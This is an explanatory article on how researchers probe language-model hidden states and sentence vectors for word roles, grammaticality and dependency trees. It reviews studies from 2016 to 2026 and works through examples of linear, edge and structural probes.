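# Probing sentence representations for word roles and grammatical structure

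## Sentence vectors, word roles and probes

"The doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer helped the doctor" contain the same five words but describe opposite events. A neural language model turns each sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and bases all its further processing of the sentence on them. Researchers study what in those vectors could distinguish the two sentences, and more generally whether the vectors record who did what to whom and how the words fit together grammatically. They usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a linguistic property from the vectors. They also measure distances between vectors, rebuild vectors from words and roles, or edit vectors and observe how the model's output changes.

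The simplest way to build a sentence vector is to add the vectors of its words, but the sum doesn't depend on word order. In a toy example from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues' *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" and "jump dogs" are both [2.6, 1.5]. The two doctor-and-lawyer sentences would also have identical vectors, so no probe could tell them apart.

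A model has to link "doctor" to the position it occupies, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. One possible solution is a separate vector for every word in every position (doctor-as-subject, doctor-as-object), but McCoy and colleagues doubt that large language models use it, because they would have to learn an enormous number of combinations. They favour the tensor product representation, which multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role and then sums the results.

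### Hidden states, and how to get one vector from many

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the hidden state. Attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has 12 layers with 768 numbers in each hidden state. If each word and the full stop count as one token, "The doctor helped the lawyer." has six tokens and therefore yields 72 vectors.

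Which of the 72 to probe matters a lot because GPT-2 and most later models are causal, meaning a token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the word "doctor", a causal model has the same state for "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the doctor was helped by the lawyer", so that state cannot show whether the doctor does the helping. In BERT, a bidirectional model from 2018, every token's state can depend on the whole sentence.

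Often a researcher wants one vector for the sentence. With hidden states h₁ to h_T at some layer, there are three common recipes:

- take the state of a special token at the start of the input, h₁, as is usual with BERT;
- average the states, (h₁ + … + h_T) / T;
- take the state of the final token, h_T.

*PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 such recipes for causal models, including one that averages only over tokens in subject-verb-object triples identified by a parser. Because the parser adds grammatical information, a probe's success on the resulting vectors would be hard to credit to the model alone. The start-token recipe works poorly in causal models because the start token comes before the whole sentence and cannot be influenced by any of it.

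The remaining options are averaging the token states and using the final token's state. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) argues for the final token because only its state can depend on the whole input, while an average also includes states computed from only the beginning of the sentence. But *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) notes that a causal model is trained to predict the next token, not to summarise a sentence in its last state. One workaround is to prompt the model for the sentence's meaning in one word and take the vector at the end of the prompt. Another is to retrain the model to produce sentence vectors. Middle layers also often do better than the last one. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that final-token vectors get sharply worse at capturing sentence similarity as the input gets longer, while averages hold up. This is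 probably a minor problem for the short sentences typical of experiments on word roles.

The full stop is a popular choice of final token. McCoy and colleagues argue that it is the earliest place where information about the complete sentence can collect. They tested this by training a separate decoder to rebuild the sentence from the full stop's hidden state alone. On simple subject-verb-object sentences, the decoder made no errors at any of the five layers they tried in each of seven models, so the state distinguishes "The captain helped the baker" from its reverse. On sentences with more varied syntax, the decoder typically reproduced more than half of them word for word.

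### Sentence autoencoders

A sentence autoencoder is designed to represent each sentence x as a single vector z. An encoder compresses x into z, and a decoder has to rebuild x from z. Training maximises log p(x | z), the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original sentence. The space of possible z vectors is called the latent space.

Nothing in that objective governs the gaps between the codes of actual sentences. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, drew a straight line between the codes of two sentences in a conventional autoencoder and decoded points along it. Between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal" came strings such as "horses are to buy any groceries". (Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, reprints this path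 as the output of a variational autoencoder. It is the output of the conventional one.)

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, changes what the encoder produces. For each sentence it gives a probability distribution q(z | x), normally a Gaussian with its own mean and variance in each dimension, and the decoder works from a random sample of it. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

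The reconstruction term, on the left, is the expected log probability of the original sentence when z comes from q(z | x). On the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(z | x) departs from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian centred on zero. It equals zero only when the two are identical. Felhi derives the objective from an identity:

log p(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

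The last term is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the sentence, and calculating that true distribution usually takes too much computation. But a divergence is never negative, so dropping the term leaves a lower bound on log p(x), which training increases.

The latent space is expected to be smooth because the two terms oppose each other. Reconstruction alone would push the encoder to shrink its variances towards zero, which would bring back the conventional autoencoder with its isolated points. The KL term penalises this. For one dimension with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which grows without limit as σ² approaches zero and also grows as μ moves away from zero. Each sentence therefore occupies a cloud near the origin, and the decoder has to produce something close to the sentence from anywhere in that cloud.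 Because the clouds are packed together, a small step in the latent space should change the sentence only a little and leave it grammatical. This happens in the paths that Bowman and colleagues print for their VAE, one of which goes from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was quiet for a moment" and "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn".

A few printed paths are weak evidence of smoothness, and smoothness would not show that the codes record word roles. Bowman and colleagues judged that the codes along such paths mostly captured the number of words and their parts of speech, which are the same in "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer helped the doctor".

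VAEs for text are also prone to posterior collapse. When a strong decoder can predict each word well enough from the words before it, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to set q(z | x) equal to the prior for every sentence. The KL term then falls to zero and z carries no information about x, so a probe on z would find nothing, whatever the decoder had learned about grammar. Bowman and colleagues countered this by phasing in the KL term gradually and hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. On a standard news corpus, their VAE's KL term was still only 2 out of a total loss of 101, rising to 15 out of 125 when the decoder received no preceding words. Their encoder and decoder were small recurrent networks, but later systems used pretrained transformers instead. For example, Optimus, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*,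 connects a BERT encoder to a GPT-2 decoder through one latent vector.

### Roles and trees

Swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" in "the doctor helped the lawyer" changes both their grammatical roles and their semantic roles. Grammatical roles are the words' syntactic functions in the sentence. Before the swap, "doctor" is the subject and "lawyer" is the object. Semantic roles, which many authors call "thematic roles", are the parts people or things play in the event described. Here the doctor is the agent, the one who acts, and the lawyer is the patient, the one affected by the action.

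In a passive sentence, the grammatical subject is not the agent. In "the lawyer was helped by the doctor", "lawyer" is the subject, but the lawyer receives the help. The doctor is the agent, but "doctor" appears in a by-phrase, which grammarians class as an oblique. A vector that recorded only which noun was the subject would therefore group this sentence with "the lawyer helped the doctor", while one that recorded only the agent would group it with "the doctor helped the lawyer". Active sentences alone cannot show whether a probe has picked up the subject or the agent.

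Subject and object are two types of link in a dependency tree, a parse that connects each word to the word it depends on. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the verb "helped" is the root, so it depends on no other word. "Doctor" depends on "helped" as its subject, and "lawyer" depends on "helped" as its object. The first "the" and "clever" depend on "doctor", and the second "the" depends on "lawyer". In "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", "clever" depends on "lawyer" instead, but the subject, verb and object are the same.

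### The linear probe

The standard probe is linear. Given a frozen vector h, meaning one that the probe's training cannot alter, it computes

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b).

Here y is one of the possible labels, such as "subject" or "object". The matrix W has one row per label, and b has one number per label. Multiplying h by W and adding b gives each label a score. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. For a 768-number hidden state and two labels, the probe has 1,538 adjustable numbers.

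To train the probe, a researcher runs the language model over labelled sentences and stores the vectors. The training procedure then adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(y | h) for the correct label. The language model's weights do not change. After training, the researcher tests the probe on new examples and compares its accuracy with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

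The meaning of a probe's score depends on what the researcher holds out of the training data. If "doctor" is nearly always a subject in both the training and the test sentences, a probe can do well by recognising the word "doctor". *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for parts of speech, where a probe can get the category right from the word's identity because many words belong almost exclusively to one category. Using every noun equally often in each role prevents the probe from inferring roles from the nouns themselves. Testing on sentence structures absent from training keeps it from doing well through a rule of thumb about word order. A control task gives the probe randomly assigned labels to measure how well it does by memorising alone.

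Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether a classifier for word roles works on sentence constructions missing from its training data. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, active and passive, plain and cleft ("it was the man who gave the woman the milk"), and included versions of each with the agent and recipient swapped. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentence vectors, whether the two sentences assigned the roles in the same way. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs. Across BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, all released between 2018 and 2023, accuracy was mostly below 0.6, with chance at 0.5. Accuracy at the best layer, which was in GPT-2, ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions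 were held out. This looks more like a rule that fits some constructions than a general record of who did what.

This seems at first to conflict with the perfect reconstructions that McCoy and colleagues got from full stops, but the two tests require different things. Their decoder was a six-layer transformer, which is far more flexible than a linear classifier. The subject was also always the second word in their simple sentences, so word order was enough to get every sentence right.

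### Decodable, organising, used

A good probe score is evidence that a property is decodable, meaning that some function of the chosen kind can predict it from the vector. People often make two stronger claims, that the property organises the representation and that the model uses it, but each of these needs its own evidence.

A property organises a representation only if differences in that property account for much of how the vectors differ, or of which sentences lie close together. Shen and colleagues test this by reversing the usual probe. They predict the hidden states from linguistic features, remove one group of features, and measure how much more of the variation in the states goes unexplained. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds with better than baseline accuracy, yet removing the phonetic features made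 almost no difference to the reconstruction. In BERT, removing grammatical features made the reconstruction worse even when the word features were kept, though removing the word features had a larger effect. This ranking is slightly uncertain because a group's measured contribution also depends on how many features it contains and how rich they are.

Denning and colleagues instead measured how close sentence vectors were to each other. They took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared each with its passive, which keeps the roles, and with its role-swapped version, which keeps the construction. In all four models, the role-swapped sentence's vector was closer to the original's, whereas people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive more similar. The vectors may have recorded agents and patients, but construction affected their closeness more than roles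 did.

A probe can find information in a representation that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation draws on. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small numerical example. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final state equals Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is either −2 or −1, which is always lower than the first, so the model always answers 0. A probe could read the correct answer from the state every time, even though the model is right only half the time.

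*From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports two scores for each layer. The first comes from a trained probe. The second comes from passing the same hidden state through the model's own output matrix, with no additional training, to measure how strongly the layer already favours the right next word. This score is closer to the model's own computation, but both are measured without changing the hidden state.

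Showing that a model uses the information in a vector requires changing the vector. McCoy and colleagues edited a model's internal representation of the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" moved from the subject's adjective position to the object's. The model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

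## Classifiers trained to read grammar from vectors

Researchers have probed sentence vectors for linguistic properties since at least 2016, when most sentence encoders were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. By 2019 they were also probing the hidden states of single words. The newest probes, from 2026, test whether a model's vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Many of these probes scored well, but the scores are hard to interpret because a probe can often get the same score from sentence length, word identity or word position as it would from grammar.

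### Length, word content and word order

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, measured how much of a sentence's surface form its vector preserves. They compared a recurrent sentence autoencoder with a plain average of word vectors, at sizes from 100 to 1,000 numbers. On the frozen vectors they trained a classifier with one hidden layer to do three tasks:

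- length: put the sentence into one of eight length ranges;
- word content: given the sentence vector and a word's vector, decide whether the word occurs in the sentence;
- word order: given the sentence vector and the vectors of two of its words, decide which word comes first.

Classifiers predicted sentence length from the autoencoder's vectors with 82% to 87% accuracy for all but the smallest vectors, compared with 20.1% for always guessing the most common length range. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, accuracy on word order reached 91%, compared with 50% by chance. All the probing sentences came from the encoders' own training data, so these scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new sentences.

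The averages also scored 70% on word order, even though averaging, like adding, discards order. The classifier was using word identity, since some English words tend to come before others. When Adi and colleagues trained it on the two words alone, without the sentence vector, it scored only about 3 points lower than with the averages, but far lower than with the autoencoder. They then shuffled the words of each sentence before encoding it. The averages fell to chance, but the autoencoder's score dropped only slightly, so word identity does not explain the autoencoder's result.

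Classifiers predicted sentence length from averaged word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, and replacing every word with a random one barely reduced this. Here the cue was the magnitude of the average. If word vectors were independent draws centred on zero, the average of n of them would have an expected squared magnitude 1/n times that of a single vector, so longer sentences would tend to have smaller averages. Adi and colleagues found this shrinkage in their data.

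The autoencoder's vectors record word order almost as well for scrambled strings as for English sentences, so they seem to record positions rather than grammar. The decoder depended much more on real English. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely the rebuilt sentence matches the original, fell from 32.5 to 8.2 on shuffled sentences. Skip-Thought, an encoder that learns by predicting the sentences before and after its input, was also more sensitive to shuffling than the autoencoder, and its length accuracy fell from 82.1% to 68.2%.

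### Is this noun the agent?

In an active sentence, knowing which noun comes first is enough to identify the agent. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed a task for which this would not be enough. The classifier has to decide, for example, whether "professor" is the agent of "recommend". The answer is yes for "the administrator was recommended by the professor" and no for "the professor was recommended by the administrator". They also proposed sentences like "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", where "the school" comes directly before "recommended" but is not its agent.

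Ettinger and colleagues' pilot experiment was simpler. Every sentence contained "school" as agent or patient in an active or passive clause. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500 reached 91.2% accuracy with Skip-Thought vectors. It reached only 48.0% and 48.6% with two kinds of averaged word vectors, so the words alone did not reveal the role of "school". But because there were only two constructions, a classifier could infer the role from the position of "school" and signs of the passive such as "by". They acknowledged that simple order heuristics could solve the task.

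A much stricter follow-up, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), generated active and passive sentences with and without relative clauses, using only nouns for people and verbs that suit any of those nouns. The classifier received a sentence vector and codes for one noun and one verb, and had to decide whether the noun was the verb's agent. The noun-verb pairs in the test never appeared in training. A parallel task asked only whether the noun came before the verb.

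| Sentence vector | Noun before verb? (% correct) | Noun is agent? (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 55.0 | 51.3 |
| Autoencoder trained on corrupted input | 92.9 | 63.7 |
| Skip-Thought, reading forwards | 93.2 | 62.3 |
| Skip-Thought, reading both ways | 88.7 | 63.2 |
| InferSent, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4 | 50.1 |

The order task had the same format as the agent task, so the format cannot explain the low agent scores. The vectors recorded which word came first but very little about who did what. Even the agent scores of 62% to 64% might not reflect roles. The near-chance score of the averages rules out word identity as the explanation, but not a partly successful rule based on word order, because averages would fail at that too.

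### Ten tasks for one vector

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a larger set of tests that take only the sentence vector as input. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all 5 to 28 words long and taken from a corpus of books. The encoders were two recurrent networks and a convolutional one, which combines neighbouring words through small sliding windows. They trained each encoder in seven ways, including rebuilding the input, translating it and writing out its parse tree.

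The table gives accuracies for a majority guess, for averaged word vectors and for the better of the two recurrent encoders, trained either as an autoencoder or to translate English into German.

| Task | Majority | Averaged words | Autoencoder | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 99.1 | 79.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 |
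| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 52.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 90.9 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 83.5 | 89.5 |
| A noun or verb replaced? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
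| Two clauses in reverse order? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 |

None of the ten tasks directly tests who did what to whom. Subject number and object number come closest, since a classifier should need to know which noun is the subject or object before it can report its number. Conneau and colleagues kept the test's target nouns out of the training data, so memorising individual nouns would not help. But nouns in the same sentence tend to agree in number. In 75.9% of the test sentences for subject number, the subject's number was also the most common among the sentence's nouns, so a rule that ignored grammar could get about three quarters right. Averaged word vectors, which contain no record of which noun is the subject, scored 82.1%. The autoencoder scored 87.0%, only 5 points higher, and an untrained copy of its encoder reached 85.8%.

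Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a classifier might estimate tree depth from sentence length alone. Conneau and colleagues chose their sentences to break this link, and a classifier given only the length scored 18.1%, no better than guessing. Length therefore can't explain the autoencoder's 45.5%, but averaged word vectors account for much of it.

The autoencoder scored only 17.5% on word content, although it was trained to reproduce the words. The information was probably there in a form that the classifier could not extract, so a low probe score does not prove that information is absent. A high score can also overstate how well an encoder represents grammar. The encoder trained to write parse trees scored 95.1% on subject number, even though a manual check had found only 88% of the labels correct. The labels came from the same parser that supplied its training trees, so it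 had apparently learned the parser's mistakes.

### Edge probing

A single vector for the whole sentence does not show which words' representations contain the information about roles. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, therefore probed the vectors of individual words and phrases. They called the method edge probing because each test item is a labelled link, or edge, between two parts of a sentence. For "Mary pushed John", it works as follows:

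1. The frozen language model produces a vector for every token.
2. The researcher marks two spans, such as the verb "pushed" and the noun "Mary".
3. A small trained layer combines the vectors inside each span into one. Vectors outside the spans play no part, so anything the probe picks up about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary".
4. A two-layer network takes the two span vectors and gives a probability for each possible label, such as agent or patient.

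The same procedure works for grammatical relations if the spans are a word and the word it depends on. Tenney and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. They compared each model with its non-contextual word vectors, which stay the same from sentence to sentence.

For the larger of two BERT models, context raised F1 from 76.3 to 94.6 on core semantic roles such as agent and patient, and from 80.2 to 95.4 on dependency relations. On other semantic roles, such as purpose and cause, F1 rose less, from 76.9 to 86.9. The baselines without context are high because word identity alone often reveals the role, so only the gain over them is something word identity cannot explain.

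Nearby words could explain much of that gain. Tenney and colleagues tested this with ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, by letting the baseline probe use two words on either side of each word. This probe reached 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies and core roles. The full model's advantage was clearer over long distances. Its F1 on dependencies fell by only 7 points from adjacent words to words eight tokens further apart, while the local baseline's F1 fell quickly.

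The classifier could still be relying on word order. In ordinary English text, a noun before the verb is usually the agent and a noun after it is usually the patient. BERT's hidden states contain information about position, and none of the baselines separates this from information about roles.

### Subjects and objects in unexpected places

One way to separate these cues is to train a probe on ordinary subjects and objects and then test it on nouns for which the cues disagree. Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, did this with multilingual BERT. For each of 24 languages, they collected 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects from transitive clauses, leaving out pronouns and passive subjects. For each layer of the model, they trained a separate classifier with one hidden layer on the nouns' hidden states. In layers 7 to 10, accuracy passed 90% for most languages.

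The more informative tests used nouns unlike those in the training data. The first kind was the intransitive subject, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer laughed". English treats this noun like the subject of a transitive verb, but Basque is ergative, meaning that it gives the noun the same case as an object. The classifiers usually labelled intransitive subjects as subjects, but did so less often when trained on Basque or on Hindi or Urdu, which are partly ergative. The training data contained no intransitive clauses, so the classifiers could not have copied this pattern from labelled examples. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only one ergative language and two partly ergative ones, and classifiers trained on Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, tended to show the same pattern.

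Classifiers trained on one language also worked on the others, with an average accuracy of 82.6% at layer 10. This makes it unlikely that they relied on particular words or case endings from the training language. They could still have relied on word position, because subjects usually come before objects in most languages.

The classifiers gave no clear label to passive subjects, which are not agents. Animacy also affected the results. With grammatical role held constant, a noun for a living being had a 16% higher probability of being labeled "subject". Papadimitriou and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree, mixed with meaning. The classifiers therefore relied partly on word identity, and the study measured its influence instead of excluding it.

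To separate the effects of word identity and grammar, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, compared nouns in typical and untypical roles. They trained the same kind of probe on 864 subjects and 864 objects in English, using BERT and GPT-2. To estimate each noun's likely role from the word alone, they also trained a probe on the models' non-contextual word vectors. "Chef" is more likely to be a subject and "onion" an object, so both nouns have their typical roles in "The chef chopped the onion" and untypical ones in "The onion chopped the chef".

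For typical nouns, probes trained on BERT's vectors were accurate from the earliest layer. For untypical nouns, probes on the early layers mostly predicted the role that the noun suggested, and accuracy became high only after the middle layers. Most nouns in ordinary text are typical, so average accuracy over all nouns would have been high at every layer and hidden this improvement.

Even when a noun is untypical for its role, the other words in the sentence can reveal that role. In "The onion made the chef cry", they make it fairly clear what happened. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore took sentences from a corpus and swapped the subject and object, keeping every word the same. In the higher layers, the probes identified the roles in both versions with high accuracy. Neither the noun nor the set of words around it can explain this, because both were identical in each pair.

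The difference was in word order, and the researchers tested whether one simple cue, a noun's position early or late in the sentence, was enough. They scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. Accuracy on untypical nouns fell to near chance, so rough position was not enough. But the scrambling also disturbed the order of nouns and verbs, so the test does not exclude a rule such as "the noun just before the verb is the subject". The swapped sentences do not exclude it either, because almost every English clause with both a subject noun and an object noun follows it.

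GPT-2 gave similar results, which shows how well such a rule can work. It is a causal model, so its state at "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef" depends only on "The onion". A probe can correctly label that noun a subject only because nouns at the start of an English sentence are usually subjects.

### Probes for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 apply the method to more recent language models and to a different property, whether a sentence is grammatical. This property does not show who did what, since "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer helped the doctor" are both grammatical. But recognising some errors requires information about which noun is the subject. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb agrees with the nearer noun, "cabinets", instead of its subject, "key".

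Researchers usually test a model's knowledge of grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. They check whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. But probability also depends on a sentence's length, how common its words are and how plausible its content is, so it is a possible surface cue for a grammaticality probe.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made their training data by altering 50,000 ordinary sentences, inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling a stretch of five. In each of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token to separate the originals from the damaged copies. Insertion and deletion change a sentence's length, and randomly inserted words often do not fit. A probe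 could learn those cues and still fail on subtler errors, so the main test used sentences that linguists had written or collected.

On three English benchmarks of this kind, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. The probes were worse than probability at telling plausible from implausible sentences when all were grammatical, which suggests they were not mainly detecting strange content. The English-trained probes also worked to some extent in six other languages. For example, the Gemma-2-9B probe scored a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. But probability did better on Dutch minimal pairs.

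Wang and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between probe scores and sentence probabilities, from 0.09 to 0.47. The probe could still have used probability as a cue, because a linear regression predicted sentence probability from the same hidden states, explaining 51% to 68% of the variance at the last token.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this cue directly. They studied 25 models released between 2019 and 2025, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is even simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the average vector μ₁ of the grammatical training sentences and the average μ₀ of the ungrammatical ones, and computes

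θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The classifier, with weights θ, labels a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x is greater than zero. Before fitting it, Li and Kim subtracted from each sentence's vector the average vector for sentences with the same final token, so that a difference between full stops and question marks could not explain the result.

They fitted the probe to example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested it on BLiMP, a collection of 67 minimal-pair datasets that each target one kind of error. The probe succeeded on between 9 datasets (13.4%) for Pythia-14m, the smallest model, and 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B, the largest. It succeeded on at least 27 for every other model.

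A probe counted as successful if its mean accuracy was significantly higher, and at least 5 points higher, than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. Shuffled labels give about 50%, so a probe could succeed with 55%. In a later experiment on the five models with the strongest signals, mean accuracy on English was 66.6%. The 94.0% therefore means that there was a signal, weak or strong, for nearly every kind of error, not that the probe judged 94% of sentences correctly.

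To test whether the probes relied on sentence probability, Li and Kim trained new ones on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary test data. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.19 points, which is strong evidence against probability as the main cue.

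They also tested where in the sentence the signal appears, using 40 of the datasets, in which annotations mark the word that makes one sentence of each pair ungrammatical. Probes succeeded at that word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word just before the error, so earlier differences in vocabulary cannot explain the result. Similarity in length and shared words between the training and test datasets raised accuracy, but the signal remained after a regression removed their contribution.

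Probes fitted to plausible sentences lost only about 1 point on average when tested on implausible ones. Some probes for grammaticality also picked up properties such as plausibility or truth, but when Li and Kim removed the direction that these properties shared with the grammaticality probe, the probe's accuracy hardly changed. Transfer between languages varied more. In the Llama models, probes fitted to English worked nearly as well in other languages as probes fitted to those languages, but far fewer succeeded in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

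## Recovering syntax trees from distances between word vectors

The classifiers described so far each tested for a single property or a single link between two words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain the whole dependency tree. They trained a transformation of the hidden states, called a structural probe, to make the distance between two words' transformed vectors match the distance between the words in the tree.

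Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words. In "the clever doctor helped lawyers", "doctor" is one link from "helped" and two from "lawyers", because the path runs through the verb. A full table of these distances shows which words are linked, since those are the pairs at distance 1. Tree distance can differ a lot from distance in the sentence. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", where "was" comes right after "store" but is linked to "chef".

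### The structural probe

The probe measures the squared distance between the hidden states of words i and j after multiplying both by a matrix B:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

B is the only thing the probe learns. It allows the probe to ignore the parts of the hidden states that have nothing to do with syntax. If d(i, j) is the tree distance and n is the number of words in a sentence, the loss for that sentence is

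(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|,

summed over all pairs of words. Training adjusts B to reduce the total loss over a corpus of annotated sentences.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than ordinary ones, but did not establish why. The reason may be geometric. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the others. For ordinary distances to match these counts, the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of dependents, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances can match them if every link has a length of 1 and is at right angles to all the other links. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two words then equals the number of links between them.

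The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words without loops and has the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to link pairs of words from closest to furthest, skipping any link that would complete a loop. The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of links in the annotated tree that also appear in the predicted one. It ignores punctuation, the type of each link and which word depends on which.

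Here are some invented squared distances for "the clever doctor helped lawyers", with the true tree distances in brackets:

| | the | clever | doctor | helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.9 (2) | | | |
| doctor | 1.3 (1) | 1.0 (1) | | |
| helped | 2.3 (2) | 2.1 (2) | 1.2 (1) | |
| lawyers | 3.2 (3) | 2.8 (3) | 1.9 (2) | 1.1 (1) |

The errors in the ten distances add up to 2.6. The loss counts each pair in both orders and divides by 5², which gives 5.2 / 25 = 0.208.

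"The" and "clever" are the closest pair, so the first link joins them. The next three links are clever–doctor (1.0), helped–lawyers (1.1) and doctor–helped (1.2), which connect all five words. The correct link between "the" and "doctor" (1.3) is left out because it would complete a loop. The predicted tree contains three of the four annotated links, for a UUAS of 75%. But a UUAS means little without a baseline. This tree links each word to the next one, so a method that used only word order would also have scored 75%.

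Hewitt and Manning also trained a second probe, with its own matrix B, to predict a word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root of the tree. Training minimizes the average absolute difference between ‖Bh_i‖² and the depth of word i over the words. In the example, "helped" has depth 0, "doctor" and "lawyers" have depth 1, and "the" and "clever" have depth 2. The deeper word in each link is the dependent, so the depths determine the direction of the links.

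### Results against the baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with annotated parses. The correlation in the table compares the ranking of predicted distances with the ranking of true distances. The last column shows how often the depth probe identified the root.

| Representation | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
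|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

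The untrained recurrent layer is the most demanding baseline. It mixes information from the whole sentence but has random weights, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. Training raised the score of the same kind of layer from 59.8% to 77.0%. This is good evidence that the trained vectors contain something about syntax that the probe could not have learned from just any informative vectors. The comparison is less exact for BERT, because all the vector baselines start from ELMo's word vectors and none is an untrained BERT.

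The probe also needed only a small part of the vector space. Each of BERT-large's hidden states has 1,024 numbers, but shrinking the transformed vectors to 64 or 128 numbers barely reduced accuracy.

### Adding the type and direction of links

Even a perfect structural probe would give identical distances for "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer helped the doctor", because in both sentences each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. The depth probe can't distinguish the sentences either, since both nouns have depth 1. It could show that both nouns depend on "helped", but not which is the subject.

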